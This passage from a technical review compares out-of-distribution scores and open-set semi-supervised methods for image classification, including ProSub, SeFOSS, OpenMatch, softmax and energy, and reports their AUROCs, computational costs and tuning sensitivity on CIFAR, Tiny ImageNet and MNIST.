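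Another test helps separate the effect of the score's formula from the effect of training on the unknown classes. Wallin and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet into 70 known classes, 70 unknown classes that appeared in the unlabeled set and 60 that appeared nowhere in training. ProSub's AUROC was 80% for the unknown classes it had trained on but only 71% for the new ones. OpenMatch had 69% for both, while SeFOSS had 68% for the classes seen in training and 74% for the new ones. If the two sets of unknown classes are equally hard, at least 9 points of ProSub's result seem to depend on having trained on the classes it detects. This is legitimate for filtering, since the images to be sorted are the ones in the unlabeled set, but it would be misleading to credit the gain to the score's formula.

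### What the alternatives cost

Energy takes almost no extra computation, since it uses the logits that the network already produces. But it has no fixed range, so a threshold such as 0.95 is meaningless for it, and SeFOSS has to derive its thresholds from the labeled images.

OpenMatch adds a two-output detector for each class and a consistency-loss weight that Saito and colleagues tuned for each dataset. Its training can also be unstable, and in Wallin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 it often collapsed after a good start. Stopping at the best validation accuracy prevented this but required a validation set of 5,000 labeled images (50 per class), twice the 2,500 used for training. SeFOSS didn't need that validation set, and adding those images to its training set raised its accuracy to 76.2%, compared with 63.3% for OpenMatch. Early stopping didn't help OpenMatch when the OOD images were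 random noise, and its AUROC there averaged 42% and varied greatly between runs.

For ProSub, the weight of the self-supervised loss ranged from 10 to 50 depending on the dataset. A bad combination of weights can ruin training. With 5,000 CIFAR-100 labels, test accuracy was 77.3% at the best setting tried and 12.3% at the worst. Choosing the weights required another 5,000 labeled images for validation, although these can be added to the training set afterward. The AUROC stayed high as long as the assumed share of ID images didn't exceed the true share.

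OpenCoS requires a separate round of pretraining and a large network. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, its accuracy was 36.4% with a ResNet-50 and 26.5% with the smaller network common in SSL research.

The disagreement score needs memory for every head and every class, so Kong and colleagues reduced the number of heads from ten to six for 810 species. They also warn that the loss used to make the heads differ applies to ID images too and can destabilize training when there are few classes.

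### Where softmax is still competitive

After ordinary training is complete, softmax confidence often does about as well as newer scores that use the same network outputs. *TriScore* (2026) includes a test whose out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from held-out classes of the same dataset. The number in each name is the number of known classes, TIN stands for Tiny ImageNet, and the values are AUROCs in percent.

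| Known classes | Softmax | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-6 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-50 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| TIN-20 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| MNIST-6 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Softmax is slightly better than energy with six CIFAR classes and about two points worse in the other three cases. Its average over the four is 83.4%, almost the same as the 83.5% for TriScore, a new method that combines energy with two further tests of each image. A score based on the distance to the nearest training images in feature space has the best average, 84.9%. The choice of score makes little difference in this test, which isn't about SSL but uses the kind of OOD image that a filter has to find.

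The choice of features can matter far more than the choice of score. *Open Horizons* (2025) reports that the energy score's AUROC was 65% with a ResNet-50, 71% with a ConvNeXt-Tiny and 87% with CLIP, a network pretrained on image-caption pairs. Distance-based scores did poorly on the first two networks but reached 88% with CLIP, only half a point more than energy.
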